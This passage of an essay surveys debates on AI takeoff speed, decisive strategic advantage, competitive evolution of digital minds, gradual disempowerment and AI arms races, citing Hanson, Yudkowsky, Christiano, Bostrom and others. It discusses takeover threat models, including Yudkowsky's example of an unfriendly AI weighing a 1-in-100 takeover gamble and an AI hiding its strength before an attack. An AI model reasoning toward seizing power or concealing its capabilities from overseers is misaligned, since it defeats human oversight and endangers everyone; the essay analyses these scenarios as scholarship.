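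Hanson objected that a firm using its ems for research gives up the rent they could have earned from customers. He also argued that profiting from ems would not necessarily make the firm better at inventing cheaper ones. The economist James Miller added that a rival with a worse design could borrow the money it needed if lenders expected it to eventually make a profit. Shulman answered that, until the secret leaked, the leader would get far more research for each dollar than anyone else could. He also said lenders might be unable to collect from a borrower that had become too powerful for the law to control.

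Hanson was right that a leader using ems for research gives up the income from renting them out, but it might still choose research. If another month of private research would double the value of its secret, it would have a strong reason to wait. But a firm that needed much more hardware might have to sell early, which would attract competitors and regulators. Shulman thought governments would probably seize such a firm before then, so the contest might end up being between states.

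### How much a lead is worth

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the argument more exact by asking how much additional intelligence an AI would gain from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. As an illustration he used the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, this small difference in the mechanism would have made the number double every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

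He then described three possibilities for AI. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Suppose an investment of work *w* returns only its logarithm, and the AI adds this return to its original investment. With *w* = 1,000, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In that world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would.

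If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Each AI would contribute only a tiny part of the progress in computer science, so it would depend mainly on others' discoveries. If *k* is far above 1, the first AI to get good returns from improving itself becomes much more intelligent by changing its software and using computers it can obtain without waiting for new chip factories.

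These cases combine how large the returns are with who receives them. If a thousand firms shared a very high *k*, there would be an explosion without a single winner, while a low *k* inside one firm might still give it a useful lead. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his scenarios combined several things that could vary separately, and proposed that each side state which growth curves past experience would rule out.

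In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual time gap between competitors. The United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was about four months ahead of the United States with a satellite. If a takeoff lasts days and the leader is months ahead, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If a takeoff lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

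The shape of the growth curve also matters. Suppose a follower is always three months behind the leader. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable. Suppose instead that capability is proportional to 1/(time left until the curve becomes infinite), which is the earlier equation with *p* = 2.

| Leader's time left | Follower's time left | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
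|---|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 |
| 1 week (¼ month) | 3¼ months | 13 |

If the leader is ahead by a time *L* and has a time *T* left before the explosive curve ends, the ratio of leader to follower is 1 + *L*/*T*. Until about four and a half months before the end, this curve gives the leader a smaller advantage than steady doubling would. An observer could therefore watch several evenly matched projects for years and wrongly conclude that none of them would ever pull far ahead.

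The illustration assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader's success. If leaks reduced the lead to one week, the ratio with a month left would be only 1.25. Hanson's point about copying therefore matters most when growth is fastest. But copying also has to speed up as growth does, and people who need weeks to understand a stolen design may be too slow. In an extreme example Yudkowsky gave in 2008, emulated researchers think ten thousand times as fast as people, so a fifty-minute lead gives them almost an extra year of work.

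A high ratio does not amount to a decisive strategic advantage either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and taking over would have required a terrible war. Yudkowsky had said that winner-take-all technology gives its owner the option of taking over, which the owner may decline. An AI would have that option only if its greater intelligence gave it a way to disarm its rivals, and the growth equations do not show how much more intelligent it would have to be.

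### How their predictions turned out

About fifteen years after the debate began, when GPT-4 was among the strongest AI models, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened. The review judged Hanson's record slightly better, on the grounds that someone who had believed him would have been slightly less surprised by events than someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

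Yudkowsky clearly won the argument over Cyc, Lenat's project to give a computer common sense from hand-entered facts. Hanson had thought it promising, while Yudkowsky had thought most of its entries had no meaning for the system. Later language models did much better without Cyc. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to arrive before brain emulation, and the review gave him some credit because AI was progressing quickly while emulation still looked distant.

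Hanson's predictions about computing power held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability might run on a 2008 desktop computer, or even one from 1996, given the right design. The modern period of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system trained on graphics chips. According to the review, the computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky later argued that researchers used so much because they did not know how to manage with less. That may be true, but he still failed to predict how much they would need.

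If AI progress takes enormous data centres, a takeover by a small, secret project is much less likely, because large projects are expensive and hard to hide. The need for data centres is weaker evidence against a takeover by a large company or a government. Few projects could compete, and the one with the most hardware might gain the advantage Shulman described.

The review also sided with Hanson on sharing. Researchers had largely settled on neural networks, and mostly on a single type called the transformer, so an improvement to transformers could help with language, speech and images. People could also adapt a network trained for one task to another. Some commenters disagreed. One thought it was still practically impossible for two language models to exchange what they had learned, except by training one on the other's output. Another said that developers mostly trained new systems from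 scratch and threw the old ones away, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

Both sides had evidence, because methods were spreading more easily than the knowledge inside a particular model. Methods probably matter more to a rival trying to catch up, but they spread partly because researchers chose to publish them and moved between companies. A common design makes copying possible, but a leader can make it harder by keeping its improvements secret.

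The argument over human knowledge was harder to judge. In 2011 Hanson said that ordinary people, with all that civilisation has accumulated, would outcompete a group with better brains left alone in a forest. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for rapid progress in narrow tools. Language models fit Hanson's position better, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing. However, a machine that needs that writing to reach human level may not need people to go further.

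One commenter thought it was already clear that short timelines and very general AI designs favoured Yudkowsky, while the importance of computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell their products to the world favoured Hanson. The points in Hanson's favour bear more directly on a local takeoff, because UberTool was supposed to stay out of the market until it could dominate it.

Yudkowsky had also allowed that programmers might push a system that could not improve itself up to average human ability, though he thought this less likely than other paths and said it would count somewhat against his view. Systems such as GPT-4 fit that description fairly well. But he ruled out programmers then pushing such a system smoothly past the cleverest humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. That prediction is a much better test of his view than anything the review could score,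 because it concerns what happens after AI becomes good at AI research.

### The argument with Christiano

Late in 2021 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had taken over arguing for gradual change. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Christiano expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output was then growing by about 2.8 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

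Christiano argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a useful machine before the machine itself, and that the worse version is already useful. Yudkowsky doubted that economic figures would give much warning. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until after a more dangerous AI had appeared, and an AI planning to attack might pretend to be weaker than it was. If world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one year, that would therefore be good evidence for Christiano's view. If it did not, people might find out only when it was too late to prepare.

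They also returned to the comparison with chimpanzees. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about seven million years ago, a small part of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same fraction of the history of AI up to 2021 is about one year. On that scale, AI could pass from a chimpanzee's level to a human's before the economy had time to react. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make an enormous difference. In Alexander's paraphrase, chimpanzees were like a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire anyone to sell them. AI companies, by contrast, want useful machines and would quickly make any simple change that improved them.

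Yudkowsky accepted that this should make AI's progress look somewhat different. But he pointed out that people who evolved to chip hand axes and outwit one another could also build nuclear power stations, so a general ability can do far more than it was selected for. Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the comparison with chimpanzees should carry little weight. That seems right for predicting dates, though the example still shows that such a jump is possible.

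On self-improvement, Yudkowsky asked why computer chips should keep improving at their old pace once minds a million times faster than people were designing them. Such a mind could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Christiano replied that before an AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. This is a good argument against a sudden jump from nothing, but it does not show that competitors will stay close. The explosive curve in the table passes smoothly through every intermediate level, and the leader still pulls away at the end.

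### What would settle it

The share of AI research that AI does is one of the most useful things to measure, but it is easy to misread. In 2008 Yudkowsky observed that automating one operation brings only a modest gain while people still have to do the others. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. A small effect today is therefore compatible with either view, and a rising share matters mainly if the remaining human work also keeps shrinking.

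Researchers would also need to know whether the gains sustain themselves. AI could improve rapidly because companies keep buying chips and hiring people, without any strong feedback from AI itself. A better test would hold hardware and staff constant and measure whether each generation of AI speeds up the next by at least as much as the previous generation did. Shrinking gains would suggest a fizzle or a slower takeoff. On the explosive curve in the illustration, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so a company with sixteen months left would see successive doublings take eight, four, two and one months.

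Researchers could not tell whether one project could win without measuring the distance between competitors. They would need to compare internal systems as well as released products, since a company may keep its best system for its own research. They would also need to find out how long rivals take to reproduce an advance and how much of each company's progress comes from outside the company. A lead that stays at three months becomes more valuable as growth accelerates.

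Hanson's view would be much less plausible if one company made most of its progress with its own AI and its rivals fell further behind in capability. Yudkowsky's would be less plausible if AI did nearly all the research at several competing companies and kept improving well beyond human ability, but none of the companies pulled far ahead of the others.

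## Would open competition destroy what people value?

If many companies and countries reach superhuman AI at about the same time and none pulls far ahead, they will go on competing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that this competition would eventually eliminate most of what makes a future worth having. This is the strongest argument against a distributed order, because it applies even if nobody is malicious or makes a mistake. It requires only that agents differ from one another, copy themselves and want the same resources. Hanson supplied one of the argument's main supports, although he opposed planning for a singleton.

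### A race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used economics to try to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. He wanted to replace the guesses about how societies develop that astronomers had mostly relied on. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, thought that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy.

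In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty except for "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. He assumed that colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony chooses its own strategy, that technology has stopped improving, and that the process lasts a very long time. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it.

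Let *R* be the resources a colony has when it launches, *C* the resources needed for each seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. The colony then founds, on average, *G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*) new colonies at the front of the wave, where every oasis is still free. If it has enough resources for 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, *G* is 2. Because the colony's line is multiplying, a rival could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send them farther before they stop, and its line would still survive while moving ahead. Another colony could then overtake that rival in the same way. The front reaches its top speed when *G* has fallen to 1, because any line that tried to go faster would die out.

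This can happen without anyone giving up their values, because colonists who spend time or energy on anything except speed fall behind, leaving only those who don't at the front. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore the rest. For instance, collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences rush after the front instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation.

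Enforceable property rights would remove the reason to race. After Hanson announced the paper on the Extropians list in March 1998, Wei Dai, another member, suggested that nearby colonists could enforce these rights. Hanson replied that property rights could only slow colonisation, because without them it already moves as fast as possible. He argued that anyone who cheated would get ahead of the enforcers, and that the resources needed to catch a cheat would grow roughly exponentially with the distance. If he was right, an agreement on property rights would have to bind everyone before the first cheat leaves.

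In his 2005 note, Bostrom cited Hanson's model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton. Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to explain why he found a world of many sovereign powers abhorrent. Hanson did not share this reaction. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life a million years from now, he wrote that he was neither praising this future to encourage it nor criticising it to warn people. He could imagine better and worse worlds, so his attitude would depend on the realistic alternatives. He thought the colonists he described could find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives.

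He did agree with Bostrom that stopping the race would take a strong central government, which could do it by keeping all colonists alike for a million years. It would have to act early, because once growth near Earth slowed and the fastest colonists were far enough away, nobody could reach them with threats or rewards. But he did not recommend such a government, and his confidence in the forecast was modest. He thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants.

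The chapter also describes a less bleak outcome than the wildfire. In late March 1998, a list member had suggested that mutant "squatters" would settle behind the pioneers. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it. Ten years later he argued that if a colony leaves even a few residents behind when it launches its seeds, they can develop the oasis and then settle the empty ones nearby. Invading a developed oasis would not be worth the effort, so the residents could keep what they held. Leaving a few residents behind disadvantages the racers so little that selection works against it only weakly, but it would change the regions behind the front "from dead and empty to lively and full".

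These settlers would use their regions according to aims that the race did not select. Hanson's model alone therefore does not establish Yudkowsky's claim that competition would waste most of the universe. The claim also requires either that almost nobody ever settles down or that the racers burn most of the useful resources before anyone does.

### Minds without consciousness, or without enjoyment

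In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition could do similar damage without anyone leaving the solar system. He disputed the belief that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life. Evolution has produced conscious beings who love and play, but they persisted because they reproduced well, and the conditions that favoured them may not last.

He described two ways this could go wrong. In the first, uploaded minds outsource more and more of their thinking. A mind that needs arithmetic or language rents a specialised module that does the job better than it can. Each replacement makes the mind more productive, and minds that refuse lose work to those that accept. The economy might end up as a network of efficient modules, connected in whatever way is most profitable, with brilliant technology but no conscious being to benefit from it.

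This scenario can happen only if consciousness is unnecessary for the work and competition removes it. It could not happen if any system intelligent enough to run an advanced economy must be conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true.

In Bostrom's second scenario, the minds stay conscious but lose humour, love, art, games and friendship. Bostrom suspected that people enjoy many of these things because these once helped their ancestors reproduce, for example by displaying health and talent. An employer who can test a digital worker thoroughly and then copy it a million times doesn't need such displays. Workers who do nothing but work earn more and can pay for more copies of themselves. Hanson himself predicted such an economy, with ems earning subsistence wages.

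Bostrom considered whether extravagant displays might survive competition, as the peacock's tail has, because signals that take little effort are easy to fake. But he saw no guarantee that future displays would involve anything people now value. Minds could prove their quality through some demanding activity that gave nobody any pleasure.

He also distinguished between losing a share of the world and dying out. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, which grows by 2 per cent a year for joyless minds and 1 per cent for minds with lives worth living. After a thousand years, the second group owns about one part in 19,000 of the total, yet it is about 21,000 times richer than it was at the start. Its members could live very well if their property is secure, but they could die out if both groups need the same fixed supply of energy and the richer group can outbid or rob them.

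Bostrom saw two ways to steer evolution. A society could stop anyone from creating minds that care only about reproducing, or it could change which minds reproduce best by taxing joyless work and subsidising lives worth living. A single country that adopted either policy would put itself at a disadvantage against countries that had not, and emigrants could multiply elsewhere. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a singleton could carry out either policy.

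He concluded that if unguided evolution would preserve what people value, nobody needs a singleton to correct it, and that a bad singleton could itself push evolution in a terrible direction. But waiting for proof is risky, because by then the worst replicators might have spread too far to stop.

### Are there enough generations?

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson says that his kind of analysis works only if colonists' personalities remain fairly stable from one generation to the next, there is enough variety among them, and there are enough generations for selection to work. Critics have concentrated on the number of generations.

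Suppose the colonists who spend a little on art leave 1 per cent fewer descendants in each generation than those who spend nothing. After 10 generations, their numbers relative to the others have fallen by only about 10 per cent. After 10,000 generations, almost none are left. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so crossing it takes 10,000 generations if colonists stop every 10 light years, but only 10 if they stop every 10,000 light years.

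*Space races*, a paper from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, contrasts Hanson's colonists with colonists who travel very long distances in few generations. Hanson's colonists settle at short distances, so selection has many generations in which to shape them. The paper says that competition might lead the long-distance colonists to different strategies. Hanson's chapter assumes that such voyages are too dangerous, because a seed is more likely to fail the farther it goes. The reply therefore depends partly on how dangerous long voyages would be, an engineering question that nobody can settle yet.

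Having few generations of colonists would not be enough to protect what people value if some set out determined to win. A fleet that is 1 per cent slower than its rivals is 1,000 light years behind when they have travelled 100,000, however many stops it makes, and they have already taken the best oases on that route. Hanson noted that enough colonists determined to win at the beginning could make up for a shortage of generations.

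The reply also does little to answer Bostrom's essay. A digital mind might copy itself in minutes and test a thousand variations of itself in a day. Even without space travel, selection could then go through more generations in a few years than humans have in their whole history.

### Copying the winners

Another reply is that people can adopt a winning strategy without adopting the winner's values. Paul Christiano made an early case for this in a 2013 blog post, *Why Might the Future Be Good?* Someone who cares about the distant future has good reason to gain influence first, whatever they want it for. If patient altruists and patient egoists both save, invest and expand as fast as they can, selection does little to favor one group over the other. It works mainly against impatient people, whatever their values.

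In Hanson's race, then, colonists who want to fill the universe with happy lives should travel just as fast as those who want only to travel. They need to carry one extra instruction, to stop racing and start living once more speed would gain them nothing. A few pages of text would hardly slow a seed that already carries plans for an entire industry. Digital minds could also protect the instruction against mutation by keeping several copies and comparing them.

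However, the colonists could follow the instruction only if the race ended. In space it probably would, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so there will be a last one that anybody can settle. Economic competition on Earth has no obvious end, so a company that plans to become generous after beating its rivals may always face new ones.

Christiano returned to the idea in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). He imagined that humans began with 99 per cent of the world's resources and AIs with unwanted goals had the other 1 per cent. If humans could copy every strategy the AIs used, they might hope to keep about 99 per cent of the long-run influence. He discussed many ways this could fail. For example, people need food, air and physical safety, which a machine can do without. They also cannot copy a strategy that depends on superhuman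 thinking unless they have AIs that really work for them.

Bostrom's first scenario severely tests this reply, because the winning strategy in it is to eliminate consciousness. Conscious owners might run an unconscious workforce for a century and then spend the profits on conscious lives. That works only if the workforce remains loyal and the law still recognises their ownership a century later. If it works, competition may change how people earn their wealth but not how they eventually spend it.

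Stable goals could cause trouble too. Techniques that protect a good colonist's aims from mutation would also protect a dictator's. Using them to prevent harmful evolution therefore makes a permanent bad singleton more likely, the danger Bostrom himself had acknowledged.

### Could markets and democracies correct the damage?

Goldstein and Salib, who had earlier argued for AI property rights, offer an institutional reply in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They ask whether the usual arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space, and they think most would. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who correctly noticed that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond.

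They generally look for market failures and ask whether governments could fix them. They expect AI to make bargaining easier and to help governments measure and tax the harm one party does to others. People who live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. If a few companies seized most of the resources in space, trade could gradually move those resources to those who would use them better, and governments could break up the companies as the United States broke up Standard Oil.

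This helps reduce waste after settlement, but not on the way there. Goldstein and Salib favour clear, medium-sized parcels of private property, and say that these tend to work well even if whoever arrives first keeps them. Hanson's model has the same first-come rule, which makes his colonists race. Later trade cannot recover the resources they burned to arrive first. To prevent that waste, someone would have to auction or divide the stars before anyone set out, and then restrain those who ignored the result.

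Goldstein and Salib imagine many self-governing planets joined in a loose federation, where large regions accept a few constitutional rules. If those rules covered everyone within reach and controlled who could claim new stars, the federation might well be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The two sides would then mostly agree on having a common authority and disagree about how much it should control.

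Goldstein and Salib also measure success differently from Bostrom. They rely on theorems showing that in an ideal market, no one's preferences can be better satisfied without frustrating someone else's. They think such markets can produce good results even when the participants are selfish. But a market could meet this standard even if all its participants were unconscious modules. Goldstein and Salib admit that lasting bad values would be more worrying if welfare consists of things like pleasure, art or friendship. Bostrom expected competition to remove those things, so they cannot answer him by appealing to market efficiency alone.

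### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply a similar argument to present institutions. Bostrom described selection among minds, whereas they are concerned with competition among companies, governments and cultures. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
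2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in these roles, and competition punishes any company or country that refuses to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Those who control AI wealth can use it to influence laws and culture, which then make it harder for people to recover economic power.
5. Eventually people cannot regain control, and they may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

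This could happen even if no AI plotted against anyone and every AI obeyed its owner, because an owner under competitive pressure might still choose to replace people.

Goldstein and Salib begin their reply by arguing that if AI takes most jobs, most voters will want the government to tax AI and share the proceeds, because they do not want to starve. With that money, people will remain the economy's main customers, so companies will still make what people want even if machines do nearly all the work.

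In their disempowerment argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues accept that taxes could prevent starvation, but think a government that lives on AI profits will have little reason to represent its citizens. They draw on research into "rentier states", such as the oil monarchies of the Gulf. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's account, a rentier state gets most of its income from abroad and needs only a small part of its population to produce it. A government that taxed privately owned AI, they argue, would still depend on the AI's owners, who could shut down production or refuse to pay. They cite Norway as a country that has great resource wealth and still responds to its citizens.

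Goldstein and Salib also use "selectorate theory", which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need. A dictator with $100 million and 100 essential backers can give each $1 million. A democratic leader with the same money who needs 10 million voters could give each only $10, so a hospital or a road is a better way to win their support. Goldstein and Salib see no reason this should change when machines do the work. Even if one private company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could easily elect a government that would seize its wealth or regulate it heavily.

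They doubt that human labour must become worthless. They repeat their earlier argument that AIs could still gain by hiring people, unless both need the same scarce inputs, and add that customers might pay more for human work. They accept that this could fail if AIs become so intelligent that explaining a job to a person costs more than the job is worth.

Goldstein and Salib's plan for voting shows how difficult Bostrom's problem is. If AIs could vote, a rich person could produce millions of loyal AI voters and in effect buy an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting the AIs' share of the vote, restricting how fast they can reproduce, or requiring that new AIs vary in their political views. They think many such rules would belong in a constitution, where ordinary majorities could not change them. These rules change which minds can multiply and gain power, much as Bostrom wanted a singleton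 to do. A country that adopted them alone might lose ground to one that let its AIs copy themselves freely, which is why Bostrom thought national policies would fail.

### Do votes keep their force?

Goldstein and Salib expect political rights to keep controlling governments that no longer need people's labour. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think those rights have worked largely because governments needed people. Much of the rest of their disagreement follows from this. If votes still control governments, voters can tax AI, spread its ownership and keep the economy working for them. If not, a government or company can ignore voters, and data-centre owners have little leverage in threatening to stop production once automated police can seize their data centres.

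One of Goldstein and Salib's own arguments for democracy makes this assumption look doubtful. They borrow a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites give poor people the vote because they fear a revolution. The vote makes the promise of redistribution credible, since the rich cannot easily take the vote back when the danger passes. The argument therefore depends on citizens being able to threaten a revolution. Goldstein and Salib concede that advanced surveillance might remove that threat, though they reply that cheap new weapons might instead make citizens more dangerous. They add that a ruler's AIs might have goals of their own and make demands on him. Neither possibility is reassuring for ordinary people, whose bargaining power could depend on a constant threat of mass violence in the first case and pass to AIs in the second.

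Marx's mistake is not conclusive evidence either, because nineteenth-century workers could strike, and governments needed them to fill factories and armies. Their success shows what liberal institutions can do when ordinary people are indispensable. Norway is better evidence for Goldstein and Salib because it kept its democracy after finding oil, but it still depends on its people to run and defend the state.

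Researchers could test the disagreement by comparing democracies that automate at different speeds. They could measure how much tax revenue comes from human labour, how widely households own AI, and how much governments still need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. They could check whether laws continue to follow majority opinion as governments depend less on their citizens in these ways. If redistribution grew as jobs disappeared, and governments continued to obey elections and courts that they could safely ignore, Goldstein and Salib's position would be much stronger. If governments kept holding elections but paid less attention to what most voters wanted, the case for gradual disempowerment would be stronger.

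Timing is a problem for any such test, because a country could remain responsive while it needed human police and then change quickly when it no longer did. Researchers would learn most from places where governments automate administration and security early, while people elsewhere still have enough power to act on the results.

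## Secrecy, sharing and the danger of a race

The competition Bostrom and Hanson described would change posthuman life over many generations, but a race to build the first superhuman machine could do its damage all at once. A team that fears losing may skip the precautions that would keep its machine safe. Hanson thought people could start such a race simply by expecting one, while Yudkowsky thought the technology would tend to produce a single winner whatever people expected. Their disagreement also bears on whether researchers should publish their work, since sharing it might reassure rivals but also help them catch up with the leader.

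### A war that begins with a belief

In *Total Tech Wars*, the post of 29 November 2008 that provoked Yudkowsky's defence of singletons, Hanson argued that people can describe any new technology as a conflict, because it makes some people richer than others and leaves a few worse off. They can also describe any conflict as a total war, in which the other side wants complete victory and can gain only what their own side loses. People who believe this stop cooperating with the other side, tolerate little dissent at home and put everything into growing stronger. Their rivals then have good reason to do the same. Hanson concluded that "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". The fighting may come late or never, because a side can grow quietly for years and turn its wealth into weapons at the end.

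He also explained why big technologies lead people to think this way. A large technical change makes the outcome of any contest less certain, which gives hope to the side that was likely to lose and worries the side that was likely to win.

Hanson accepted that brain emulation could make one group enormously rich overnight, if that group made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers were already very cheap. If the modelling was finished while computers were still expensive, emulations, or "ems", would replace human workers gradually as computer prices fell. In either case, he wanted firms to seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves depend on one another, as firms usually do. He argued that anyone who expected a total war over ems had to explain why this technology was different, since every big technology brings somebody large gains. He added that governments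 have wasted a great deal of money on technological races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

### Yudkowsky's payoffs and three landscapes

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would never have used a phrase as inflammatory as "total tech war" and that a technology can have a single winner without any battle. He thought that people were already in a winner-take-all situation with AI, that no mistake was needed to create it, and that getting out of it would take special effort and might be impossible.

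Yudkowsky asked Hanson to consider an "unFriendly" AI that alone has nanotechnology. It gets 10 units of whatever it values if it shares its technology and trades, or 1,000 if it takes over the universe. Yudkowsky expected it to choose the 1,000, and asked whether Hanson disagreed or merely thought that people should not say so.

These payoffs leave little room for deterrence. Even if a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, it does better on average by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of 1,000 equals the 10 it would get without attacking. The AI only has to want something that more matter and energy would help it get. It does not have to hate anyone or think of itself as being at war. But Yudkowsky's example assumes that the AI has a decisive lead, and Hanson doubted that any AI would have one. He also replied that an AI that saw itself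 in a total war would of course fight, and that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly".

Yudkowsky then described three kinds of technological landscape:

- On a smooth landscape, nobody can take everything, even if all the participants keep their discoveries secret.
- On a fairly steep landscape, secrecy lets one participant pull ahead, and its advantage compounds until it dominates the others. If they share, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate.
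- On a landscape with cliffs, or where progress is naturally hard to share, one further discovery can give somebody the option of taking over, even if everyone has tried to share. A participant could also leave the agreement, keep watching what the others publish, and add private discoveries of its own.

Suppose, on the steep landscape, that a leader working alone improves by 30 per cent a year and its rival by 20 per cent. After twenty years the leader is about five times as capable. If they use each other's discoveries, they improve at much the same rate and the gap stays small. Expectations can therefore decide the outcome, because people who expect a single winner keep their discoveries to themselves, which lets one pull ahead. Yudkowsky accepted that such expectations could be self-fulfilling on the steep landscape, but only there. He thought that nanotechnology probably belonged on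 that landscape, and that AI belonged on the one with cliffs.

Beliefs alone can produce a race even though, as he rightly said, they cannot produce a winner on a smooth landscape. Two governments that wrongly expect the first AI to settle everything may hide their work, threaten each other and skip safety tests, which does harm even if neither could have won.

Yudkowsky also pressed Hanson to say what he would do if AI did turn out to be winner-take-all. Hanson answered that in a total war he would fight to win or, failing that, to help the people who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky thought this gave up on peace much too early. He wanted Hanson to look for ways to avoid the war, and suggested, without endorsing the idea, regulations to slow AI down in favour of enhancing humans. Hanson then said that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his coalition. Their remaining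 disagreement was mostly about how far one AI could jump ahead.

### What a government would do with a lead

James Miller had predicted a race a week before Hanson's post. He imagined a group with $300 million to spend on the first em, which he called a "bot". The group could use about $3 billion worth of hardware by renting computers at off-peak times for only a thousand hours. The first bot might think at a tenth of human speed and cost far too much to be useful. But everyone would expect computers to become cheaper, so governments would spend trillions of dollars on bots years before they mattered to the economy.

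Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would both prefer to slow down and make the bots safe, but that each would do better by taking huge risks, whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to win and the Americans would feel able to go slowly, but China's growth made him doubt it. Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win. Miller suggested that Hanson ask what John von Neumann, who had advocated a first strike against the Soviet Union, would have done.

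Shulman argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that a government would seize any firm close to developing cheap ems. He thought a state with a lead could fill its em population with nationalists or ideologues who watched one another, then disarm the world's dictatorships and solve the coordination problems that separate states cannot. People with quite different politics might choose this course because they would expect the alternative to be Hanson's subsistence-wage economy, followed by a wasteful race to colonize space.

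Shulman took another reason to think such control possible from Hanson's own scenario. In that economy most ems rent the hardware they run on. Suppose that millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live in a Google server farm, and a new programming language makes her skills obsolete. Copies of Bob, who knows the new language, can pay more for the hardware, so the owner evicts the Alices, which kills them. Shulman asked whether millions of closely related people would accept this peacefully when they could find allies among other ems who expected the same fate. If they resisted, human investors would probably lose their property. But if they accepted it, because somebody had found a reliable way to make ems obey, a government could use the same method to build an army of ems and create a singleton.

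Hanson doubted that early ems would be so obedient. Projects would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty, and he noted that even twins fight. The dilemma is also less strict than Shulman made it. People who accept an eviction because the police enforce it might still refuse to help conquer the world, so a society could protect property without an army that obeys every command. But an em facing death has less to lose by resisting than a human tenant facing eviction, and a police force able to kill millions of ems would give a government dangerous power.

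### Why AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) compared software minds with nuclear weapons. Several writers had called for regulation to slow the technology down. Supporters of the Singularity had answered that competition between governments would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman and the mathematician Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom's group at Oxford, later explained why the nuclear history might be a poor guide (Shulman and Armstrong 2011).

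They worried that a government would use its AI to speed up all its other research. If research became a hundred times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to 25 years of progress at the old rate. A state that far ahead might find a safe way to disarm its nuclear rivals, which no single generation of new weapons is likely to provide. They did not expect military robots to upset the balance of power, because a country with slightly worse drones can still rely on its nuclear weapons.

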